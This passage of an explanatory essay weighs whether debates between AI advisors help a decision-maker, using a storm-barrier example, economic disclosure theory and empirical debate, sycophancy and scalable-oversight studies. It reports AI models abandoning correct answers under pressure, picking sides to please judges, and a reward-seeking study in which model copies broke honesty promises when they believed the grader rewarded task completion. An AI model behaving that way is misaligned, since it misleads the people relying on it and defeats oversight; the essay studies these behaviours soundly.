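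Chen also calculates a limit on how accurate such combinations can be. If all the models are wrong on the same fraction β of the questions, no method that ends by choosing one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. This includes a debate whose winner's answer becomes the decision. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, which makes β about 5.2 per cent. On graduate-level science questions, β was 12.7 per cent when the models had to write their own answers, as they usually would for a minister, instead of choosing from a list. However, a minister who reads the arguments may think of an answer that neither advisor gave, and the limit does not apply to such answers.

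In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. A vote discards a correct answer that only one or two models give, but in a debate those models could explain it. This is a good reason to debate instead of vote, though two advisors are less likely than 15 to include one with the right answer.

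A minister also needs estimates, such as how much water the river carries in a wet winter. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities and tended to be wrong about the same ones in the same direction. If their biases had been independent, averaging the 15 estimates would have reduced the bias by a factor of about √15, or almost four, but in the main comparison it did not reduce the bias at all. Mistakes in the answer key could make errors look shared, but the pattern hardly changed when the researchers removed the answers that looked doubtful. Two advisors in a debate may therefore both underestimate the river.

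The evidence that different models make the same forecasting errors is weaker than it looks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the outcomes of 568 past forecasting questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro concludes that the three work like a single oracle with some noise. But each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), and the shared outcome alone produces a high correlation. If two people independently wrote down random probabilities between 0 and 1 for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75.

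Spiro's results are a better sign of shared error, because all three models overestimated the chance that the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If newer models have the same tendency, a minister who asks two of them whether the barrier will be finished on time could get two optimistic answers.

### Unequal opponents

A minister could reduce shared mistakes by choosing a weaker model as the second advisor. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the stronger advisor might then win even when it was wrong, a problem that self-play avoids.

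Even models from large companies can be unevenly matched in debate. In Carro and colleagues' debates about moral and contested questions, o3 won more than 70 per cent of the time. Every model argued both sides, so o3 did not win by having the better positions.

The Elo rating system from chess shows what such a gap can do. A player with rating *A* beats a player with rating *B* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

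Suppose that being right is worth 70 points in a debate, which gives an honest debater a 60 per cent chance of beating an equally strong liar, as in the toy model of training. Suppose also that one advisor is 100 points stronger than the other, about the gap that Carro and colleagues estimated between o3 and the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Who is right | Chance that the right side wins |
|---|---|
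| Either of two equal advisors | 60% |
| The stronger advisor | 73% |
| The weaker advisor | 46% |

If each advisor is right equally often, the right side still wins about 59 per cent of the time on average. But when the weaker debater is right about the barrier, it wins less than half the time, and repeating the debate does not help because the same advisor has the advantage each time. The harm is smaller if the stronger debater also tends to know more, which is plausible. But o3's success on questions with no correct answer suggests that a model can be persuasive without knowing anything its opponent does not.

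Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured a different gap, between the judge and the debaters. In each test, one model judged while another played both debaters, who argued for opposite answers over three rounds. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues expected this because a more capable liar also faced a more capable opponent. This protection depends on both debaters improving, so it does not extend to a minister with one strong advisor and one weak one.

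Engels and colleagues also estimated how often weaker systems could successfully oversee systems 400 Elo points stronger in general ability. Their estimate was 51.7 per cent for debate and 13.5 per cent or less for the three other games they studied. This comparison makes debate look better than it is. A judge who guesses between two positions will be right half the time, so the result should give little reassurance to a minister who knows far less than the advisors.

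Speaking last can also give an advisor an advantage. When the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings. The second speaker could answer everything its opponent wrote and then finish with a statement the opponent had no chance to answer.

### Advisors that aim to please

The minister's advisor loses no reward by giving way, and earlier training may have taught it to do so. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. A common explanation is that a model trained on people's approval learns to seek it.

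*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that this explanation fits only some of the behaviour. The study tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished products. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" appeared before a multiple-choice question. In another, the model answered first and the user then objected.

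A model can change its answer because the claim was influential or because it was unsure to begin with. To separate these causes, the team measured how firmly the model held its answer:

gap = log *p*(its own answer) − log *p*(the suggested answer).

If the model gives its own answer a probability of 80 per cent and the suggested one 10 per cent, the gap in log-probability is ln 8, or about 2.1. The suggestion can change the answer only if it closes that gap.

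Every base model gave weight to claims in the question, and gave more to a professor's claims than to an unreliable source's, so this form of deference comes from the text that models learn to predict. Models learn to give way in conversation later in training. When the user only expressed doubt, base models mostly kept their answers, but every finished model dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held them. When the user named a different answer, most finished models gave up firmly held answers almost as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up its firmest answers less often.

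In the barrier debate, an advisor that is right about the pumps might therefore drop the point just because the opponent or the minister objects. The models in this study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the best current advisors may be less likely to give way. In earlier studies that Yao and colleagues review, simple objections made chat models abandon between 10 and 80 per cent of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

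How the minister speaks to the advisors may also affect their advice. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models and found more sycophancy when users committed more firmly to a view, with commands having the strongest and most consistent effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes earlier research on personal advice, in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. A minister who begins by announcing a firm intention to build the barrier may get less resistance from both advisors.

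An advisor may even choose its side to please the judge. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then asked which position it preferred to defend. The models frequently switched to the position the judge was likely to favour, but rarely changed sides when told nothing about the judge. The models had been told to persuade, so switching was a sensible tactic. But ministers' opinions are often public, and two advisors that are free to choose sides could both defend the minister's view.

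Models can also learn to aim for whatever their grader rewards, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that shares the developer's aims. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two as follows.

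1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents that said the grader rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty.
2. They trained another copy on documents that said the reverse.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete the task.

For a version of o3 from late in its training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so what the model believed the grader rewarded had come to affect its behaviour more as training went on. These versions came from a training run without safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. The results therefore do not show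 how strong this habit is in the advisors that companies sell.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seekers to be least reliable when nobody is grading them or when the grader makes mistakes. Either condition could arise in a staged debate. A reward-seeking advisor might treat the minister as a grader and argue for whatever seems likely to win approval, or it might conclude that nobody is grading it and behave in ways that were never tested in training. Good results on honesty tests would not rule this out, because a reward-seeker would also be honest when it expected its honesty to be graded.

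Debate training might strengthen the same habit, since its judge is also a grader. But a false answer that would please the judge gets less reward when an opponent exposes it.

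## What competition between biased advisors can reveal without training

The minister's verdict does not retrain either advisor, so the theory of debate training gives no reason to expect them to be honest. Economists have long studied a similar problem, asking how much a decision-maker can learn from lobbyists or expert witnesses whose interests are fixed. Under some conditions all the relevant information comes out, so a staged debate may sometimes carry a guarantee even without training.

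### Facts that advisors can hide but not forge

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It assumes that the information is verifiable, meaning that an advisor can keep a fact secret but cannot fake one, because the decision-maker can check whatever the advisor produces.

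Suppose the barrier decision depends on four questions, and there is a document that proves the answer to each. One advisor wants the barrier built whatever the facts are, and the other wants it refused.

| Question | Answer | Who wants the minister to know |
|---|---|---|
| Will the gates hold against the highest tide on record? | Yes | The pro-barrier advisor |
| Can the pumps keep up with the river in a wet winter? | No | The anti-barrier advisor |
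| Will the riverbed support the foundations as designed? | No | The anti-barrier advisor |
| Did the builder finish its last barrier on budget? | No | The anti-barrier advisor |

The minister gives the barrier one point for each favourable answer and will approve it if the expected score is at least 2. The true score is 1, so the right decision is to refuse. Before hearing any advice, the minister thinks each answer is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable.

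If both advisors know all four answers, the pro-barrier advisor shows the minister the test of the gates and the anti-barrier advisor shows the other three documents. The minister calculates a score of 1 and refuses. Each advisor would have hidden the facts that hurt their case, but whatever the answers are, every fact helps one of the advisors, who then has a reason to reveal it.

With only the pro-barrier advisor, the result depends on whether the minister trusts it. A trusting minister learns about the gates, counts half a point for each of the other three questions, and approves the barrier with an expected score of 2.5. A sceptical minister, who knows that the advisor is biased and has all four answers, reasons that it would have shown any other favourable ones. This minister concludes that the other three answers are unfavourable and that the score is 1.

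Milgrom and Roberts reach the same conclusion more generally. A sophisticated decision-maker who is well informed about the issues and the advisors' interests may not need competition. Competition is not generally enough for other decision-makers, but it can reduce the knowledge and sophistication they need if the advisors' interests are sufficiently opposed. It can therefore help a minister who knows no hydrology and might not notice that nobody had mentioned the riverbed.

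The next table shows what happens to the minister's estimate when the conditions change.

| Advisors | Trusting minister's estimate | Sceptical minister's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One for the barrier | 2.5 | 1 |
| One for and one against | 1 | 1 |
| Two for the barrier | 2.5 | 1 |
| One for and one against, but neither knows about the builder's budget | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One for and one against, and both can forge documents | 2 | 2 |

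A second advisor with the same interest as the first adds nothing. Their interests might match because both companies do business with the builder, or because both advisors want to please a minister who has already praised the project. The sceptical minister still gets the right answer, but only by knowing that both advisors favour the barrier.

Forgery does more damage because each advisor can produce four documents supporting its side. The minister then has contradictory evidence on every question, returns to the initial estimate of 2, and would approve the barrier whatever the true answers were. Language models can write a plausible pump report in seconds, so the result depends on whether the ministry can trace a document to an independent source.

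In practice, advisors can often lie, but lying is costly. A company caught lying could lose a contract, for example. Vaccari's *Efficient communication in organizations* studies yes-or-no decisions under these conditions. It counts communication as efficient only if the decision-maker does as well as with complete information and nobody bears the cost of misreporting. A minister might therefore learn the truth through inefficient communication, if the advisors spent a lot on misleading material that had to be answered.

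### What silence means when advisors may not know

When neither advisor knows a fact, the minister has to decide what to make of their silence. Lefebvre and Martimort (2026), in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, model groups that first have to find facts and then choose whether to reveal them. Let *p* be the minister's initial probability that an answer favours the barrier. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the probabilities that the pro-barrier and anti-barrier advisors have found the answer. Only the pro-barrier advisor would reveal a favourable answer, so it stays hidden with probability 1 − *e*₁. An unfavourable one stays hidden with probability 1 − *e*₂. If both advisors are silent, the probability that the answer is favourable becomes

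*p*(1 − *e*₁) / (*p*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*₂)).

Suppose *p* is one half. If the only advisor is pro-barrier and finds 90 per cent of answers, its silence lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. If there is also an anti-barrier advisor who is equally likely to find the answer, and both are silent, the probability stays at 50 per cent because the minister cannot tell which of them might be hiding something.

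A lobbying group that is alone on a topic has to investigate thoroughly, because policymakers hold its silence against it. A rival on the same topic makes silence less damaging, so both groups investigate less. Lefebvre and Martimort show that groups therefore specialize in different topics, even though they would prefer not to.

A ministry could copy this by making one advisor responsible for the pumps and the other for the foundations. But lobbyists in the model work harder because a bad inference hurts them, whereas an AI advisor may not care what the minister infers. AI advisors from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so both are more likely to miss the same fact.

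### Claims that nobody can check

Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that the speaker can make without penalty and the listener cannot verify. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), one expert advises one decision-maker.

Suppose the best height for the barrier is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres. The advisor knows the best height but always wants the barrier to be 1 metre higher than that. If the minister believed exact figures, the advisor would add a metre to the true figure. If the minister then subtracted a metre, the advisor would add two.

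Vague advice can still be believable. Suppose the advisor says only whether the best height is below or above 3 metres, and the minister builds to the middle of that range, at 1.5 or 6.5 metres. When the best height is exactly 3 metres, the advisor wants 4, which is equally far from both. It prefers the lower barrier when the best height is below 3 metres and the higher one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. But if the advisor's bias is large enough that it wants an extra 2.5 metres or more, nothing it says about the height carries any information.

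Krishna and Morgan added a second expert in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), with the two experts speaking in turn. Consulting both doesn't help if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If the experts can also rebut each other, the decision maker may learn the whole truth.

However, opposition does not help if the advisors don't care about the facts. Suppose that one advisor always wants approval, the other always wants refusal, and the minister can't check anything. Whatever rule the minister uses to turn their statements into a decision, the advisors face the same zero-sum game whether or not the barrier would work, because they can make the same statements and want the same outcomes either way. Under optimal play, the barrier therefore has the same chance of approval whether or not it would work.

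The experts in Krishna and Morgan's model care about the facts, since each wants a decision somewhat above or below the best one. In the four-question example, the advisors didn't need to care about the facts because the minister could check the documents. Similarly, Bob could expose Alice's false count of primes only because the judge could test whether 15 was prime. If a ministry assigns its advisors opposite sides and they argue only to win, it can learn only from claims it can check.

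*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) presents a way to get full information from uncheckable claims when a decision has several dimensions. Suppose the minister must choose the height of the barrier and the size of its pumps. One advisor has ties to a steel company and wants an excessively high barrier, but has no stake in the pumps. The other has ties to a pump manufacturer and has no stake in the height. The minister can ask the first advisor about the pumps and the second about the height. Neither gains by lying, however strong its bias.

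When both advisors have a stake in both choices, the minister can instead ask each about a combination of height and pump size on which its interests agree with the minister's. Battaglini proves that full revelation is possible except in special cases. One such case is when the two biases lie along the same line, as when one advisor wants everything bigger and the other wants everything smaller in the same proportions. Both advisors then agree with the minister on the same combinations, and neither agrees with the minister on the rest.

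The minister also has to know each advisor's bias quite precisely. A steel company's interests are easy to guess, but it is much harder to tell which way a language model is biased after years of training on text, ratings and rules.

### Why a ministry might pay for advocates

So far the advisors have had biases the minister did not want. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain that an organization might create biased advisors on purpose because looking for evidence takes effort and the organization may be able to base rewards only on its final decision.

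In a simplified version of their argument, the ministry postpones the project unless it has evidence on exactly one side. The searches for evidence in favour and evidence against each take 1 unit of effort and succeed 40 per cent of the time. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the ministry postpones.

Suppose first that one investigator does both searches and earns a fee whenever the ministry approves or refuses the project. Searching on one side gives a 40 per cent chance of the fee. Searching on both sides gives a 48 per cent chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), since a second discovery would cancel the first. The extra search costs 1 unit and adds only 8 percentage points, so the fee must be at least 12.5 units to make it worthwhile. The ministry would then pay 6 units on average for two searches that cost 2 units in total.

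With two advocates, each searches one side and earns a fee only when the decision goes its way, which happens 24 per cent of the time. A fee of about 4.2 units is enough to motivate each advocate to search, and the ministry pays 2 units in total on average. Advocates are cheaper because finding evidence never harms their own case.

An impartial investigator also has a reason to hide a finding that would undermine a clear recommendation. An AI advisor asked for a single recommendation might do the same if its earlier training rewarded decisive answers. Assigning an advisor to each side could help by making someone responsible for each case. But the ministry can copy only this division of labour, because it has no fee to offer a model that has finished training.

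### Debates that end too early

Disclosure also takes time, and a minister will not read every document. Kovařík and Carey study this limit in a simple game called feature debate. Each debater reveals one fact per turn for *N* turns. The facts are always true, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could then check and punish it. The judge draws the correct conclusion from each fact but does not consider why a debater chose it.

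The judge reaches the correct answer if it depends on at most *N* facts, because either debater can reveal all of them without help, but the judge's answer can be as wrong as possible if it depends on *N* + 1 facts.

Suppose the barrier works only if all ten of its main parts work, and each part is equally likely to work or not. In fact all ten work, but each advisor has only four turns. The pro-barrier advisor shows that four parts work, while the anti-barrier advisor talks about other things. The judge puts the chance that the remaining six all work at (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, and so rejects a sound design.

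A sceptical minister would do better by noticing what the anti-barrier advisor left out. The advisor needed only one turn to show a broken part, so if it knew the design and wanted to win, its failure to name one suggests that no part is broken. The judge in feature debate makes the same mistake as the trusting minister in the four-question example, who ignores what was left out.

Scepticism does not solve every problem caused by limited time, because a dishonest debater can raise a worrying point that takes longer to explain away than to make. It might say that gates of the same design once jammed in another city. Its opponent would then have to spend a turn explaining that ice caused the jam and that this river never freezes. With enough such points, the dishonest debater can keep its opponent busy until the debate ends.

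A short debate can also mislead when one side has a few strong arguments and the other has many weaker ones. Kovařík and Carey analyse evidence made up of independent facts, each of which multiplies the judge's odds by some factor. Suppose the odds start even, ten facts each double the odds that the barrier will work, and two facts each divide them by eight. If each side presents its two best facts, the odds become 1 to 16 (4/64), and the minister puts the chance of success at about 6 per cent. With all twelve facts, the odds are 16 to 1 (1,024/64), and the chance is about 94 per cent.

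If debaters present their strongest facts first, the minister can limit this error. Each side's remaining arguments can be no stronger than its most recent one, so the minister can stop the debate once the losing side can't catch up in its remaining turns. In the example, the pro-barrier side could still double the odds several more times, which is a reason to let the debate continue.

The minister can also check a debate by running it twice, with the order of speakers reversed the second time. If the minister ends up at 70 per cent when one advisor speaks last and 30 per cent when the other does, at least one of those estimates must be 20 points or more from the truth. Kovařík and Carey prove a corresponding bound for optimal debaters, and suggest that a large effect of speaking order is a sign that the debate is not tracking the truth. A small effect is weaker evidence that the debate is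 tracking it, since both orders could lead to the same wrong answer.

### Biases that cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) apply the economics of persuasion to AI. They ask when a user can do as well with several misaligned AI systems as with one whose interests exactly match the user's. They give a condition on the systems' interests taken together.

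Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the minister of taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be its value to advisor *i*. All values lie between 0 and 1. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights *w*ᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every possible state of the facts

|Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the advisors' interests, shifted by a constant, must always be within ε of the minister's interests, but no single advisor's interests have to be close to the minister's.

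For example, two construction firms might compete to build the barrier, each with ties to a different advisor. Both advisors care about flooding as the minister does, but each adds 0.2 to the value of hiring its own firm and subtracts 0.2 from the value of hiring the rival.

| Decision | Value to the minister | Value to firm A's advisor | Value to firm B's advisor | Average for the advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
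| Hire firm A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hire firm B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Refuse the barrier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The biases cancel exactly. If they do so whatever the facts are, ε is 0. Collina and colleagues then prove that at any equilibrium the minister's expected result is at least

*U** − 2ε,

where *U** is what the minister could get from a perfectly aligned advisor. The proof also requires the outcome to be the same whichever advisor adopts the most helpful policy. This holds if such an advisor could lead the minister to the best action, because the minister would then take that action no matter who had recommended it.

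The argument has three steps.

1. At an equilibrium, no advisor would gain by switching to the most helpful policy.
2. The weighted average of the advisors' results would therefore not rise if one of them switched.
3. That average follows the minister's own result to within ε both before and after the switch, so the switch could not improve the minister's result by more than 2ε.

Suppose that a third firm, which has no advisor, would build a barrier worth 0.7 to the minister, and that both advisors value it at only 0.5. Their average is 0.2 too low for this option and correct for the others. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the average makes it 0.1 too low for this option and 0.1 too high for the others, so ε is 0.1, and the minister could lose up to 0.2 compared with having an aligned advisor. An advisor tied to the third firm could correct this error, so a wider range of advisors can help even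 if the new ones are just as biased.

The condition fails badly for two advisors who argue fixed sides and care only about winning. Suppose the right decision is worth 1 to the minister and the wrong one 0. Any average of the advisors' interests gives approval the same value whether or not the barrier works, but approval is worth 1 to the minister if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The error ε is therefore at least 0.5, and the guaranteed result is at most 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for an ordinary staged debate unless the advisors also care about the city.

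Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios with a prompt that represented a person's values, then with 100 rephrased versions that represented imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted combination of the rephrased versions' ratings matched the original ratings substantially better than any single version's did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and people's answers to opinion surveys.

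The ethics experiment is a favourable case for averaging, because rephrasing a prompt is likely to scatter the results around the original. Companies that train on similar data and sell to similar customers may all produce models biased in the same direction, and averaging those models would not remove the bias. The film and survey results are more reassuring, because they come from comparing language models' answers with those of real people.

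In another version of the game, the user evaluates every system over the whole range of likely questions and then relies only on the best one. The guarantee no longer depends on whether an aligned advisor could teach the user the best action. This arrangement resembles a government awarding a long contract after a trial period, and it gives companies a reason to compete on usefulness. It helps less with the barrier, because the minister will decide on it only once.

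### Who is playing the game

The players in the theorem by Collina and colleagues are mainly the companies. Each company first commits to a rule for how its system will respond, which represents fixing a model's weights and releasing it. The user sees these rules and decides how to question the systems before a particular problem arises. If competition makes the advisors more helpful, it does so by changing how the companies train them, before the minister's conversation begins.

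The other results also assume that advisors have clear goals and choose the best available way to achieve them. Lobbyists come fairly close, since they know who pays them and can lose their jobs if they reveal the wrong document. In debate training, repeated rewards are supposed to push a model towards this behavior, but a staged debate has no comparable pressure.

The difference could help or hurt the minister. An advisor told to argue for the barrier might mention the weak pumps anyway, because its earlier training favoured candour. The advisor arguing against it might never look for the riverbed survey, or might drop the point after one objection. The sceptical minister would then be misled, because he or she treats the absence of a damaging fact from the debate as evidence that no such fact exists.

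The economic theorems therefore show what opposed advisors could reveal to a minister, but they do not predict what any particular pair of language models will reveal. Even if both advisors have read the riverbed survey, no theorem guarantees that the one arguing against the barrier will mention it.

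## Do people judge better after watching AI systems debate?

Economic theory describes what opposed advisors could reveal to a minister. To measure what people learn from debates, researchers stage them on questions with known answers and count how often the judges are right. Most of these experiments use finished AI models without training them to debate, and the minister's advisors are models of the same kind. People usually judge more accurately after a debate than before it, but they have not yet done clearly better than someone who asks a good model a question and accepts its answer.

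### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Many early experiments used short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Researchers ultimately want debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than any expert, but nobody could check the answers if they tested that directly. *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that researchers can instead measure whether debate helps someone who has not read the story judge answers about it as well as someone who has.

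In the first attempts, two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues (cited in a review by Carro and colleagues), debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had more success with human debaters, including about half of New York University's debating team. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge knew the quotations were genuine. Judges were right more often after a debate than after consultancy. They also found consultancy harder, because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of their mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

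Khan, Hughes and colleagues got similar results with AI debaters in 2024. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that people who had not read the story reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. In tests with AI judges, debaters that were better at winning also made the judge more accurate, whereas stronger consultants made it less accurate. Part of that contrast arose because the judge accepted the consultant's answer too readily, about 90 per cent of the time according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

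These gains fit economic theory about advisors who can hide facts but not forge them. A debater could leave out a passage that hurt its case but could not invent one that helped, and the opponent had good reason to quote the omitted passage.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of tasks, using weaker AI models in place of human judges. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

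The minister lacks both information and expertise. Advisors can supply the information by quoting the pump specifications, as the debaters did in the story experiments. A minister who had read every document but still could not follow the hydrology would be more like the judges in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. The evidence that debate helps such judges is much weaker.

### Subjects on which people already have opinions

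*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lists as a limitation that its judges had no prior opinions about the stories being debated, which they had never read. Its results may therefore not apply to ministers, who often have strong opinions before they ask for advice.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who doubted it, chosen from 650 candidates. They judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. They could question the AI models, which had sources to cite. A session took about 11 minutes, and the researchers analysed 448 of each kind.

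Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent in the debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent in consultancy. The advantage of debate over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and only 4.7 points for sceptics, which is small enough to be chance. Debate helped both groups by about 7 points, but a lone consultant made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptical ones 5 points more accurate.

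Debate helped partly because people were less likely to abandon a right answer. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions.

People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average of

(confidence − outcome)²,

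where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always claims to be 50 per cent sure scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. After hearing a single consultant, they would have done better to say "50 per cent" every time. After a debate, their confidence was only slightly more informative than that.

The version of the study from the 2025 NeurIPS conference also had people judge claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, according to the abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

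### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues chose ten subjects that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Each participant in the main experiment went through four steps.

1. The participant says which of two general statements is true, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.
2. The participant chooses between two specific statements and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. One pair says either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable.
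3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend the two specific statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn.
4. The participant chooses again.

Participants had to promise not to look anything up. The study collected 507 human judgements in five experiments, but the basic comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, although people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

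Accuracy before the debate was below 50 per cent because the researchers made sure that about half the participants held the mistaken general belief, and wrote the false specific statements to fit that belief. Some of the improvement might therefore come from people guessing again, which would move a low score towards 50 per cent. But 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1. If the 54 people who were wrong before the debate and the 38 who were right had been equally likely to switch, the ratio would have been about 1.4 to 1, so participants must have learned something from the arguments.

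People were still wrong in about two cases out of five. With 92 participants, the margin of error on 57.6 per cent is about 10 points either way, so the experiment does not show that they judged better than chance.

The next table combines the results on COVID-19 with those on new technologies, according to what people believed at the start.

| Subject and starting belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
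|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| New technology, correct general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| New technology, mistaken general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

People with a mistaken general belief about a technology improved the most, but they were still wrong more than half the time. A minister who misunderstands how storm barriers work might learn a lot from a debate and still make the wrong decision.

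People who were very confident in their judgements were right more often, but not reliably. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, people who were at least 85 per cent sure after the debate were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for everyone. Only 28 per cent of judgements were that confident.

The researchers also tested whether a debate about one claim helps people judge another claim on the same subject. If it does, that would help a minister who cannot stage a debate about every detail of a barrier. People were right 58.4 per cent of the time on the new claim, compared with 50.6 per cent on the original claim before the debate, but with only 89 people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

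### Several judges instead of one

A cabinet could read the debate and vote. To see whether this would help, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment and calculated what the majority of each group would have decided. The members of a group never voted together.

The groups' simple majority votes were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, the best result in the study. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority (47 against 45).

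Probability explains most of the gain from voting. If each of three people is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

Three people are more likely to make independent mistakes than one minister who reads the debate three times. But voting helps little when most members share the same misconception. With weighted voting, groups were right 44 per cent of the time after the debate if most members had started with the mistaken general belief, and 86 per cent of the time otherwise.

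Discussing a debate after reading it did not clearly improve people's judgment. In another experiment, small groups spent 3 to 10 minutes discussing the debate they had read, with a neutral coordinator. Their members were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. In a version where each person discussed the debate with two AI models that took opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but the rise could be due to chance. A cabinet might therefore do better to record each member's verdict before discussion begins.

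A busy official might also ask a third AI model to read the debate and name the winner. Whether this works depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Panels of AI judges had mixed results too. The researchers instructed some members to start from a correct general belief and others from a mistaken one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Members in the minority tended to give in, and did so more often when they were right. In panels of seven that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

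### Persuasive style

Even if people learn from debates, a debater may also persuade them in ways unrelated to the facts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with detective stories. Two AI models accused different suspects, only one of whom was guilty. Both models had the whole story and could not invent facts. The judges were 369 people recruited online, who each read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

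In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches in a style that exploits a known weakness in human judgement, such as the tendency to mistake length or technical language for quality. They did this sometimes for the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes for the side accusing the innocent suspect, so that they could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

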